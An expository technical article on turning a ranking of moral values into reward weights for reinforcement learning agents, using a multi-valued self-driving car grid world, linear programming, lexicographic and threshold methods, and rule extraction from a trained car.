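Here A and S are a policy's expected achievement and safety. The proof sets the weight to the largest value of this ratio over all states and all less safe policies, plus a small positive number ε. Every less safe policy then scores below π, so only the safest policies can be optimal. Those all have the same safety score, so the optimal ones are those with the highest achievement, as the ranking requires.

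The four routes from the earlier example show the calculation, with comfort left out for now. The long clean route scores 4 on achievement and 0 on safety, and no route is safer. Compared with it, the short route (10, −6) gains six points of achievement and loses six of safety, a ratio of 1. The market street (6, −4) gains two and loses four, a ratio of 0.5. The cobbled lane (3, 0) is as safe as the long clean route but scores lower on achievement. A safety weight of 1.01 is therefore enough to rank the long clean route first.

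At a weight of exactly 1, the short route and the long clean route tie at four points, which is why the proof adds ε. The tie also reveals a mistake in the theorem's wording. In the printed version, every policy that is best under the ranking is optimal for the weights. This is true at a weight of 1, but a car trained with that weight could still learn the short route. The embedding problem requires the converse, that every policy that is optimal for the weights is best under the ranking, and the proof is for that claim.

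The two-value result extends to any number of values by induction. If suitable weights exist for all the values below the top-ranked one, the weighted sum of those values can be treated as a single merged reward. Only two rewards then remain, and the two-value result gives the last weight. For example, if safety ranks above comfort and comfort above achievement, the designer first finds a comfort weight that protects comfort from achievement. The short route gains six points of achievement but loses four of comfort, so this weight must exceed 1.5. With a weight of 1.6, the merged scores are 3.6 for the short route, 1.2 for the market street, 4 for the long clean route and −0.2 for the cobbled lane. The long clean route already has the highest merged score, so any positive safety weight will work.

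Every policy that is best under some ranking is therefore in the convex hull. No choice of weights selects the market street, so it can't be the best route under any ranking of the three values while the other routes are open.

### Small gaps, ties and infinite models

With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The largest ratio is therefore the maximum of a finite list of numbers, so it is finite. Allowing policies that act at random doesn't change this. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that a deterministic policy is always sufficient when the weights are linear, and a random mixture can be optimal only if the policies it mixes are optimal too.

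The proof also divides by the safety gap between two policies, so a small gap produces a large weight. If the chance of an incident on the short route were p instead of 30 per cent, the route's safety score would be −20p, and the safety weight would have to exceed 6/(20p), or 0.3/p.

| Chance of an incident on the short route | Safety weight must exceed |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1 |
| 10 per cent | 3 |
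| 1 per cent | 30 |
| 0.1 per cent | 300 |

Rarer incidents need a heavier weight because, under a strict ranking, six points of achievement can't justify even a tiny risk. Each row has a suitable weight, but no single weight works for every possible risk, so weights computed for one street can fail on another. For example, at a crossing where the risk is 10 per cent, a car with the safety weight of 1.01 would score about 8 for the short route and 4 for the long clean one.

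The formula fails when the safety gap between two policies is zero. Two policies may differ in safety before the crossing but be equally safe after it, where nothing more can go wrong. The printed formula takes its maximum over all states, so it divides by zero at the states after the crossing. Leaving out every state where the two policies are equally safe fixes this. The weight isn't needed at those states, because the choice between equally safe policies should depend on achievement. At all other states the gap is positive and the argument works as before.

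Continuous models cause a more serious problem. If the state includes the distance to a pedestrian as a real number, the chance p of an incident can shrink towards zero as the distance grows. The required weight, 0.3/p, then grows without limit, so no finite weight is large enough. Continuous actions can have the same effect. Suppose a car may choose any extra speed x between 0 and 1, which gains x points of achievement and loses x² points of safety. Under the ranking, the car should choose x = 0. With a safety weight w, the car maximises x − wx², and its best choice is x = 1/(2w), which falls from 0.05 at a weight of 10 to 0.005 at a weight of 100 but never reaches 0.

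### A worked example with one state

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has one state and four actions. Each action earns three rewards, one for each value. The third value matters most, then the first, then the second. Actions 2 and 3 both earn 8 on the third value, more than the other two actions. Action 3 earns 4 on the first value and action 2 earns only 1, so action 3 is best.

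With weights (10, 1, 100), action 3 has a weighted score of 10 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 100 × 8 = 843.

| Action | Rewards | Score with (10, 1, 100) | Score with (3, 1, 4) | Score with (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4, −1) | −46 | 15 | 8 |
| 2 | (1, −2, 8) | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| 3 | (4, 3, 8) | 843 | 47 | 15 |
| 4 | (5, 3, 2) | 253 | 26 | 10 |

The first two sets of weights come from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, and the third, equal weights, is added here for comparison. All three rank action 3 first, and all three count as solutions to the embedding problem. The first two sets put action 2 second, in line with the ranking of values, but equal weights put action 4 second, although it earns only 2 on the most important value. The choice of weights would therefore affect a learner that settled on the second-best action.

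### How the algorithm finds the weights

The existence proof could supply weights directly, but they might be much larger than necessary. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that incentives are a burden on the designer, so they look for small ones. Their algorithm has three steps.

It first uses an established method called convex hull value iteration to compute the *partial convex hull*, the set of policies that are optimal for some positive weights. Ordinary value iteration computes the best score obtainable from each state by adding the reward of the next step to the best score obtainable afterwards. The convex-hull version keeps a set of value vectors for each state, one for every policy that is optimal for some weights.

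The algorithm then sorts these policies by the ranking, using the value vectors it already has. The top policy is the *reference policy*, π*, which the weights should make optimal.

The last step is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. The unknowns here are the weights:

- minimise w · V(π*)
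- subject to w · V(π*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π in the partial hull
- with every weight positive and the weight of achievement equal to 1

The dot stands for linear weighting. The constraints require the reference policy to outperform each competing policy by at least ε. If trips can begin in several states, the linear program includes these constraints for each starting state and minimises the average over those states. If the ranking changes, the designer repeats only the sorting and the linear program.

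For the four routes, the partial hull contains just the short route and the long clean route, whose value vector is (4, 0, 0). The only constraint is 6w_s + 4w_c ≥ 6 + ε, where w_s and w_c are the weights of safety and comfort. The quantity to minimise is always 4, so the program can return any pair of weights that satisfies the constraint. It could return 0.01 for safety and 1.5 for comfort, although safety ranks first. Nearly all of the penalty that keeps the car off the crossing would then come from the bumps on the short route. The sizes of the computed weights do not follow the ranking in the multi-valued car environment either.

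A reference policy with negative scores causes a different problem. If roadworks close both clean routes, the market street (6, −4, −3) becomes the reference policy and has to beat the short route (10, −6, −4). Raising either weight lowers the quantity to minimise, 6 − 4w_s − 3w_c, and never violates the constraint, so the program has no minimum and the weights grow without limit. Minimising the sum of the weights instead would avoid both problems.

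### Computing time as values are added

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured the cost of the algorithm in WalkRoom, an artificial grid-world with as many dimensions as values. Moving along a dimension costs points on the matching value, and the agent has to find the goal that requires the least movement along the most important dimensions. They varied the number of values from two to nine and the grid size from two to nine cells per dimension, with ten runs of each combination on a 12-core machine. With seven cells per dimension, the average times in seconds were:

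| Values | States | Convex hull | Sorting | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.78 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 48.83 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 695.98 | 0.0008 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 823,543 | 17,272.14 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

Computing the convex hull takes nearly all the time. With seven values, this step takes almost five hours, while the other two steps together take about a hundredth of a second. Half of the 64 combinations finished within ten seconds, and 13 took more than ten hours.

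Each extra value in WalkRoom also adds a dimension, so the number of states grows sevenfold from row to row. This explains much of the increase in running time, but the times grow faster, by factors of about 8, 14 and 25. The time per state rises from 2.4 to 21 milliseconds. A driving problem with three values could avoid this rise in time per state, but a realistic street has far more states than these grids. For Four-Room, a standard test problem with three objectives and almost 700,000 states, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the seven-value time of five hours as an upper estimate.

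### From one moral value to approximate versions

This line of work began in 2021, when Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* that, for a single moral value, the normative and evaluative rewards can share one weight, so the designer has only one number to find. Their proof raises the weight until the unethical policy that needs the largest increase is no longer optimal, at which point no other unethical policy is optimal either. They assume that some policy achieves the best possible score on both norms and praise, a condition they link to the principle that "ought implies can". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* proves a similar result for an agent with a single penalty for violating norms, again on condition that an ethical policy exists.

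The 2023 workshop paper, the source of the theorem and algorithm above, replaced this condition with a ranking, which made the result more general because in a finite model some policy always ranks best. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), the full journal article, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026. It again combines multi-objective learning with linear programming, and also reports that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values. The workshop paper had trained the car on only one order.

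*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) gives up exactness to handle larger problems. The exact methods assume that agents observe everything and that their learning reaches the optimum. The paper's method drops both assumptions and allows several agents. It first obtains a reference policy by training neural networks with a lexicographic algorithm, which always puts the ethical reward first. It then searches for the smallest weight on the ethical reward with which ordinary training produces behaviour about as ethical as the reference policy's. Each trial halves the interval that contains this weight.

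The method was tested on a game in which five agents gather apples to survive, and efficient gatherers can donate to a shared box. The game has more than 10⁶⁴ states, far too many for the exact algorithm. Six trials narrowed the interval for the weight from 0 to 10 down to a width of about 0.16. The resulting weight was 2.5 when efficient agents were a minority and 1.72 when they were a majority. Separately trained agents then all survived in 100 per cent of games in the first case and 98 per cent in the second, compared with 10 and 66 per cent for agents trained without the ethical reward. Each design required seven training runs. The evidence for these weights is experimental, since nothing proves that the agents had found optimal policies.

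### Policies that are only nearly optimal

The theorem applies to optimal policies, which neural networks rarely find exactly. Dargasz restates the 2021 result with the condition that the agent behaves ethically once it has learned a policy close enough to the optimum. How close it has to be depends on the weights. With a safety weight of 1.01 and comfort left out, the long clean route scores 4 and the short route 3.94, so a learner that stops 1.5 per cent below the optimum may be driving the short route. With a weight of 3, the short route scores −8, and an error that small could no longer lead the learner to take it.

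Minimising the weights thus removes the safety margin, and a larger ε would restore it. But weights can also be too large. In the apple game, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' success at their own task and made them only marginally more ethical. When one penalty is much larger than every other reward, the differences that matter for the task become hard to learn. Larger weights also shrink the relative differences in the one-state example, where action 3 beats action 2 by 14 points out of 47 with weights (3, 1, 4), but by only 35 out of 843 with weights (10, 1, 100).

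A trained policy can fall far short of the reference. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) first trained a simulated car with a lexicographic algorithm that adjusts its own weights as it learns. The car reached its goal in 98.7 per cent of episodes. They then fixed the safety weight at the algorithm's final value, 5.7, and trained a new car on the weighted reward. The new car never crashed, but it drove so far below the required minimum speed that it always ran out of time before reaching its goal.

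Mayoral-Macau and colleagues conclude that training had settled into a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although much better ones exist. The reported averages support this. The creeping car appears to have earned only about a third of the first car's safety reward per step, because the penalty for driving too slowly outweighed its extra credit for lane position. It also made less progress. The first car therefore scored higher on the weighted reward, so better weights alone might not have helped.

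### Why weights cannot express "safe enough"

Many people might prefer a car that is safe enough and then as quick as possible over one that follows a strict ranking. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies this kind of preference. The designer sets a threshold for every value except the last. When comparing two policies, the method lowers any score above its threshold to the threshold and then applies the ranking. Safety beyond the threshold doesn't count, so it can't justify a slower trip.

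Suppose the designer considers a safety score of −4 acceptable. Of the four routes, the market street, the long clean route and the cobbled lane meet this threshold. The threshold method selects the market street because it is the fastest of the three. No set of weights can select it, because it lies outside the convex hull.

*AETDICE* (2026) gives a similar example with three actions, where linear weights select one of the two extreme actions but never the balanced one. When the two weights are equal, the extremes tie, and any random mixture of them is also optimal. Likewise, at a safety weight of 1, the short route and the long clean route tie, so the car may take the short one every day, once a week or never. This weight therefore does not guarantee that average safety stays above −4.

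With a threshold, the designer must also decide whether it applies to the average or to each trip. A car that took the short route two days in three and the long clean route on the third would average −4 on safety and 8 on achievement, which would meet the threshold and beat the market street. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) distinguishes applying the designer's formula to the average outcome, which lets good episodes offset bad ones, from applying it to each episode before averaging. For linear weights the two criteria always agree, so no choice of weights can express the view that a clean trip doesn't make up for an earlier one that frightened a pedestrian.

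### Learning from the ranking directly

Lexicographic algorithms use the ranking during training and need no fixed weights. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes one that learns a separate estimate of future reward for each value. In each state, it keeps the actions that are within a small tolerance τ of the best on the first value, then narrows these down by the second value, and so on. For the car, it would discard every unsafe action before comparing comfort. The algorithm doesn't need a model of the street or a convex hull.

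Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a policy that is best under the ranking, given finite states and actions, bounded rewards and endless exploration. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values. Read literally, this condition rules out exact ties, but lower-ranked values matter only when there are ties, so it presumably means the smallest nonzero difference. They call the condition quite strong, because nobody knows that difference in advance. Small differences between actions require a small tolerance here, just as they require a large weight in the theorem about fixed weights.

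Skalse and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss when the tolerance τ is too large. On each of the two most important values, the learned policy scores at most τ/(1 − γ) below the policy that is best under the ranking, where γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is at most one point. This guarantee is useful for a learner that cannot be exact, and the 2023 theorem about weights includes no similar one.

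For neural networks, they propose a second version that improves each value while keeping the higher-ranked ones close to their current level. Its weights change during training, rising when performance on a higher-ranked value starts to drop. The driving experiment above used this version. Neither version guarantees safety while the car is still learning. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by training lexicographically on data collected in advance, so the agent doesn't have to cause accidents in order to learn.

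Thresholds are harder to learn than strict rankings. Most value-based algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the state that follows, without regard to what happened earlier. But with a limit of two bumps per trip, the right choice depends on earlier events. At the last junction, a bumpy shortcut is acceptable if the car has hit one bump so far and unacceptable if it has hit two. Tercan and Prabhu show that existing threshold algorithms based on this equation can fail badly on a common type of task, in which the main aim is to reach a goal and the other aims concern how the agent gets there. Some of the resulting agents never reach the goal. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which applied such an algorithm to city driving, warned that the algorithm suits only problems that tolerate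 small local errors.

Tercan and Prabhu suggest two ways around this. One adjusts the policy directly to improve the most important unmet value while protecting the values ranked above it. The other solves a series of problems with fixed constraints. The designer first checks whether any policy meets the top threshold, then adds the next threshold, and continues until no policy can meet them all. A variant replaces the threshold with a *slack*, such as "at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest trip" instead of "within 30 minutes". According to Tercan and Prabhu, the known convergence proof for slack requires amounts too small to express what users usually want.

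A designer may also postpone the choice. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir compute the whole Pareto front for a firefighting example and let the organisation's decision-makers pick a policy from it. They do this because a formula for people's exact preferences between values is difficult to write in advance.

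A designer who only wants one well-behaved car has little reason to compute weights, and could install the reference policy instead. The exact algorithm has this policy after its second step, and the approximate one has a version of it before it starts searching for a weight. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues argue for embedding because other people may train their own agents in the environment, with algorithms and priorities that the designer cannot control. If these people received separate rewards for safety and achievement, they could ignore the safety reward. Giving them only the weighted sum prevents this and still lets them use any standard algorithm.

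## Grid-world experiments with the multi-valued car

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues built the multi-valued car environment in 2023 to test whether an ordinary learner, trained on the weighted reward, would drive as the ranking requires. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that it will. The team made their own small map because they found no standard test problem that involved several moral values.

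Other researchers had already given learning agents ethical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the single-value version of the method, lists Wu and Lin (2018) among them. Wu and Lin's tests included simple driving tasks. In such work, a designer typically derives a reward from ethical knowledge and adds it to the agent's other rewards, with no formal guarantee that the agent will learn well. The thesis's case study is a program that conducts surveys inside a game and must gather as many answers as it can while staying respectful. The car experiments extended the method to three values.

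### The street, the pedestrians and the rewards

The environment is a map of square cells. The car has to reach a marked destination area, and some of the cells on the way are bumpy. Two pedestrians walk only on pavement cells and crossings.

At each time step, the car chooses a direction (up, left or right) and a speed of 0, 1 or 2, which is the number of cells it moves. The state consists of the positions of the car and both pedestrians, which the car observes without error.

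The pedestrians always walk anticlockwise. Where a pedestrian can take either the crossing to the left or the one in front, it is equally likely to take either. On one pavement cell, a pedestrian pauses for a step half the time. Nothing else in the environment is random, but these two choices prevent the car from planning a whole trip around the pedestrians' timing.

| Value | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
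| Achievement | The car reaches the destination | 14 |
| Achievement | Any other step | −1 |
| Comfort | The car drives onto a bumpy cell | −10 |
| Safety | The car runs into a pedestrian | −10 |

Comfort and safety rewards are zero in all other cases, so neither score can rise above zero. The achievement score depends only on travel time. The results are whole numbers, which suggests that rewards are not discounted. If so, a trip of n steps earns 14 − (n − 1), or 15 − n.

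### What the grid leaves out

Safety in this environment means only avoiding collisions with pedestrians. A car that drives over a crossing one cell ahead of a pedestrian loses no reward. As Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe them, the pedestrians move independently of the car, so they never hesitate, jump back or lose a turn because of it. The rewards therefore do not represent giving way, although a car may learn to wait at a crossing where waiting is the only way to avoid hitting someone.

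Collision severity is also left out, since the penalty is ten points at either speed. Comfort is defined just as narrowly, since harsh braking isn't penalized. The car can go from two cells per step to a standstill in a way that a real car could not. The grid world also has no other vehicles and no sensor errors, such as mistaking a person for a lamp post.

Such simplifications are normal in a demonstration, but they limit what a perfect safety score means, because a car could get one even if it frightened everyone on the map.

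### Fourteen policies and one clean trip

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ranked safety first, comfort second and achievement third. For one starting state, they computed the partial convex hull, which contained 14 policies. The policy that came top under this ranking has the value vector (6, 0, 0), with entries for achievement, comfort and safety in that order. It is the only policy with a perfect score on both safety and comfort. By comparison, the policy that maximises only achievement has the vector (10, −20, −7.5).

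The clean trip takes nine steps and the goal-only trip takes five, according to the formula for achievement. By taking the four extra steps, the car spares its passengers two bumps and avoids an average of 0.75 collisions with pedestrians per trip.

The paper is inconsistent about the order of the last two numbers. It defines its vectors in the order achievement, comfort, safety, but its prose describes the improvement "in terms of safety and comfort" as −20 to 0 and −7.5 to 0, the reverse order. The sentence that introduces the rewards makes a similar swap. The vector order is probably right. Bumpy cells don't move, so a car on a fixed short route crosses the same number each time, and −20 fits two bumps per trip. Pedestrians move at random, with chances of one half, so an average of 0.75 collisions is plausible. The prose order would mean two collisions per trip and an average of 0.75 bumps,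 which a fixed route could not produce.

The goal-only car evidently keeps driving after a collision. If a collision ended the trip, three out of four trips would end without the 14 points for arriving, and achievement could not average 10.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reused the environment in 2026 to study how to learn values from people's comparisons. For a baseline with the original rewards, they trained a neural network that takes the weights as an input, then ran it with 50 evenly spaced combinations of weights. The resulting Pareto front also had 14 policies, which partly supports the earlier count, though the policies themselves may differ. The network's training discounted later rewards, and 50 combinations may miss policies that are optimal only for a narrow range of weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the true front unknown.

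### A bump costs more than a pedestrian

The linear program returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Multiplying these by the penalties gives prices that follow from the published numbers, although the paper does not state them. A bump costs 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points, and hitting a pedestrian costs 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 points. Each step of delay costs one point. A ranking with safety first has thus led to a reward that punishes a bump more than a collision with a person. (If the order in the paper's prose were right after all, the two prices would change places and agree with the ranking.)

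| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under the ranking | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Goal only | 10 | −20 | −7.5 | −9.125 |

The guarantee still holds on this map, because it only concerns which policy has the highest score. The clean policy never incurs either penalty, so it scores 6 whatever the penalty weights are, and the weights used here keep the other 13 policies below 6. The size of the collision penalty relative to the bump penalty would matter if the car had to accept one or the other, but from this starting state it can avoid both.

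As with the four routes, all weights that satisfy the constraints are equally good solutions to the linear program, so the safety weight need not exceed the comfort weight. Heavier penalties would also satisfy the constraints, because raising the comfort or safety weight leaves the clean policy's score at 6 and can only lower the others. A designer who disliked the published penalties could raise the safety weight to 5, so that hitting someone carries a 50-point penalty, and the clean policy would remain the only optimal one.

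For the same reason, weights of 1, 1 and 1 also work, so simply adding up the three rewards would have made the same policy optimal. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a designer needs the algorithm. Smaller penalties would have made a better test. If a bump and a collision had each carried a penalty of one point instead of ten, the plain sum would be 10 − 2 − 0.75 = 7.25 for the goal-only policy and 6 for the clean one. A car trained on that sum would have had an incentive to drive into people, and a designer would have needed computed weights, such as 7.5 and 5.5, to remove it.

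### Training with ordinary Q-learning

With the weights in place, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained a car by Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms. For each combination of state and action, the algorithm stores an estimate of how much reward the car can still collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus the highest estimate in the new state.

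The algorithm uses only the weighted sum of the rewards, which does not show which value the car has harmed. When the car drives onto a bumpy cell on the way to its goal, it receives −1 − 7.5 = −8.5, and when it hits a pedestrian, it receives −1 − 5.5 = −6.5. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues recorded the three original rewards separately during training, and the totals per trip settled at 6, 0 and 0, matching the vector of the policy that the ranking selects.

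This confirms that the weighted reward is learnable as well as correct in theory. A correct reward is not always learnable. The simulated car of Mayoral-Macau and colleagues crept along and never reached its goal, even though its weighted reward should have favoured arriving. A table suits a small map where the car can try every situation many times.

### Reusing the weights on another street

Computing a convex hull takes hours on large maps, so a designer may want to compute weights on a small map and reuse them on a larger one. The multi-valued car's weights are poorly suited to this because they were computed on a map where, from the chosen start, no policy arrives more than four steps sooner than the clean one.

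At 5.5 points per collision, a car on another street would gain by taking any risk below about 18 per cent of hitting somebody to save a single step. It would also gain by hitting somebody for certain to save six steps. Suppose the clean route on a new map again takes nine steps, but a stream of people blocks its crossing for another eight. A lane of the same length avoids the crossing and has one bump. The published weights then give these scores:

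| Option | Achievement | Comfort | Safety | Weighted score | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on and hit one person | 6 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | Third |
| Take the bumpy lane | 6 | −10 | 0 | −1.5 | Second |
| Wait for eight steps | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | First |

The scores reverse the order that the ranking requires. If a time limit rules out waiting, the car must choose between the bumpy lane and hitting the pedestrian. The ranking then selects the bumpy lane, but the weights still favour hitting the pedestrian.

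Changing the comfort and safety weights to just above 0.8 would solve the problem on this street by making waiting the best option. If waiting is impossible, the safety weight only has to exceed the comfort weight.

A designer can also set the safety weight high enough to leave a margin. With a weight of 10, the penalty for a collision is 100 points, and the car would take a risk to save one step only if the chance of a collision were below 1 per cent. This margin is enough for many more streets, though not all. Very heavy penalties can also make the task harder to learn, as they did in the apple game.

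On a map with no clean route, the ranking would keep the car standing still, like the parked car in the earlier example. Without discounting, standing still forever loses an unlimited number of achievement points, so no finite weight can make it optimal. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use for this environment, the total penalty for standing still is 100 points. A comfort weight of about 11 would then keep the car from making a nine-step trip with one bump. Few passengers would want this, but the problem is in the ranking, which the weights would only implement.

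In the driving simulator MetaDrive, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues took the safety weight of 5.7 from one track and used it to train new cars on a more complex track with an extra lane and an extra obstacle. The new cars reached the goal in 98 per cent of runs and avoided crashes in 98 per cent. But they scored 0 out of 1 on the part of the safety reward for keeping to the rightmost lane, compared with 0.44 for the reference cars on the old track.

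The sizes of the rewards may explain this. A crash carried a penalty of 2,000 points before weighting, while driving in the middle of the right lane earned at most 0.5 points per step. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues suggest that small components can lose their influence when a designer merges all safety concerns into a single reward. The result suggests that reuse may preserve the car's ability to avoid heavily penalized events but lose the finer rules of good driving, although the two tracks are too different for a direct comparison and the same weight had failed on its own track.

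### Changing the order of the values

The clean policy is the best on both safety and comfort, so training would have produced the same car whichever of the two the designer ranked higher. The 2023 run therefore cannot show that the car prioritizes safety over comfort.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not allow achievement to rank first, which leaves four possible orders of the three values. In the two orders that put achievement last, the car makes the clean trip. If the order is safety, achievement, comfort, the car may drive over bumps to save time as long as it hits nobody. If it is comfort, achievement, safety, the car may hit pedestrians to save time as long as it avoids every bump.

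In their 2026 article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that the car's behaviour changes with different rankings. If the map, rewards and starting state are those of 2023, this change would have to come from a ranking with achievement in second place. Testing safety against comfort requires a map on which the car cannot satisfy both, such as the busy street with a time limit.

### Three rules extracted from a trained car

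A table of estimates for thousands of situations gives a person little idea of how the car drives. In *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023) tried to condense a trained car's behaviour into a few readable rules. They used inductive logic programming, in which a program searches a large set of candidate rules for a small selection that reproduces a given set of examples.

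They used a car trained by the 2023 method with pedestrians' safety ranked first. Their paper describes the other concerns as passengers' safety and reaching the goal, and refers to obstacles where the original has bumpy cells. They recorded about 36,000 runs with random starting positions and translated each situation into simple facts, such as "the goal is two cells to the left" or "a pedestrian is three cells ahead". Each decision yielded two examples. One required the rules to produce the action the car took, and the other required them not to produce any other action.

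From 4,000 examples and about 300 candidate rules, the program selected three rules in about five seconds. Training the car had taken about three hours. In words, the rules are:

- Move fast towards the goal if it is more than one cell away and a pedestrian in the same direction is more than two cells away.
- Move slowly towards the goal if it is less than two cells away and a pedestrian in the same direction is at least one cell away.
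- Move slowly towards the goal if it is more than two cells away and there is no pedestrian in the same direction.

Together they cover about 70 per cent of the examples. The rule for the last cell before the goal lets the car advance with a pedestrian close by. Veronese and colleagues point out that this could cause a collision only if the pedestrian stood on the goal, where pedestrians cannot go.

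They conclude from the rules that the car puts pedestrians' safety ahead of speed. The rules only weakly support this, because they have the car drive fast when a pedestrian is some distance ahead and slowly when nobody is ahead. As written, the rule for moving fast also applies when one pedestrian is far away and the other is directly in front of the car, because a single distant pedestrian satisfies its condition.

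Veronese and colleagues then used the rules to control the car. They added a default action, moving slowly, for situations that no rule covers, and compared the rule-based agent with the trained one in 1,000 random scenarios.

| Average per trip | Trained agent | Rule-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.325 | 4.175 |
| Obstacles hit | 0 | 0.33 |
| Pedestrians hit | 0.077 | 0.07 |

The rule-based agent is clearly worse on obstacles, while the difference in pedestrian collisions, 77 against 70 in 1,000 trips, is well within what chance would produce. Veronese and colleagues nonetheless judge the rule-based agent slightly better, leaving aside its default action, which seems to account for 79 per cent of its obstacle collisions and 52 per cent of its pedestrian collisions. But the agent needs some action in situations that its rules don't cover, so these collisions should count.

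### Why no rule covers the bumps

The program could have used obstacles in its rules, since their positions were among the available facts. Veronese and colleagues don't discuss why it didn't, but the reason may lie in the form of the three rules, which all move the car toward the goal. To get around a bumpy cell, a car often has to move sideways, off the direct line to the goal, which none of these rules can make it do. The detours are probably among the 30 per cent of examples that the rules don't cover.

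The test results fit this explanation. The rule-based agent took about one step less per trip than the trained agent and hit an obstacle on roughly every third trip, as expected of a car that drives straight at its goal. Programs that extract rules also tend to produce short ones, adding a condition on obstacles only if it accounts for enough additional examples. The extracted rules therefore omit much of what the trained car had learned about comfort, and someone reading only the rules might conclude that the car had learned nothing about bumps.

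### How a car trained for safety still hit pedestrians

The trained agent's 77 collisions do not contradict the theorem, which does not guarantee that the best policy never hits anyone or that training produces the best policy. Veronese and colleagues do not explain the collisions, which have at least three possible causes.

Some collisions may have been unavoidable. The clean vector (6, 0, 0) belongs to one starting state, but the test used random ones, and a car that starts beside a crossing may have no safe move. The weights may also have been too small for some starting states. The linear program preserves the ranking only at the starting states the designer included, and elsewhere a long wait could be penalized more than a collision, as on the busy street. Learning may also have been incomplete, because Q-learning estimates are reliable only for situations the car has encountered often,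 and a random start can put it in a rare one.

The standard deviation of the trained agent's pedestrian collisions was 0.406 per trip. It would have been about 0.27 if no trip had more than one collision, so some trips must have had more. This suggests that the collisions came from a few bad situations rather than a small, even risk on every trip, but any of the three causes could produce such situations. The absence of obstacle collisions doesn't identify the cause either. If the agent used the published weights, the penalty for hitting an obstacle was larger than for hitting a pedestrian, but obstacles are also easier to avoid because they never move.

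Researchers could separate the causes of collisions on a map this small. The exact algorithm computes value vectors for every state, so it can supply both the lowest possible number of collisions and the highest possible weighted score from each random start. If the lowest number is above zero, some collisions are unavoidable. If the car's weighted score is below the highest possible, its learning was incomplete. If the score is the highest possible and the car still hits more people than the minimum, the weights are too small for that starting state.

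## Learning the values from comparisons by simulated people

The designers of the multi-valued car wrote its rewards by hand, and such rewards can misrepresent a value. Another approach is to show people pairs of trips, ask which is better, and have a program find rewards that fit their answers. A passenger may know at once which of two trips was more comfortable without knowing how many points to deduct for a bump.

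Comparisons can also show where people's priorities differ. Suppose half the passengers in a town weight achievement, safety and comfort at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the other half at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four routes described earlier, the first half prefers the short route and the second half the long clean one. With the average weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the long clean route scores 1.6 and the short route 0.8, so the average matches only the second half's preference. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a society by several value systems, one for each group of like-minded people.

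### Agreement on meaning, disagreement on importance

Two passengers who watch the same two trips may disagree about which was safer, and so about the grounding of safety. They may also agree on which was safer but choose different trips because one is in a hurry, in which case they disagree about the weight of safety.

In their 2026 work on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define the grounding of a value as an ordering of all possible trips by how well they align with that value, with ties allowed. A reward function implements the grounding if ordering the trips by total reward gives the same result. A person's value system orders the same trips by overall preference, and the team assumes that this ordering comes from a weighted sum of the value rewards.

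Their model of a society has one grounding for everybody, several sets of weights, and a list of who belongs to which set. They assume a near-consensus on what the values mean, and name medicine as a field where one exists. Without it, two people's weights would not be comparable, since 0.6 on safety would refer to different things. The assumption can fail for a value such as fairness, which may mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work, an example that Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give in separate work on individuals, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. On the road, a cyclist and a driver may well disagree about how much room makes overtaking safe.

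### Four questions about each pair of trips

In the method for societies, a person first says which of two trips did better on each value (achievement, safety and comfort), and then which trip is better overall. Each answer is the first trip, the second trip or a tie.

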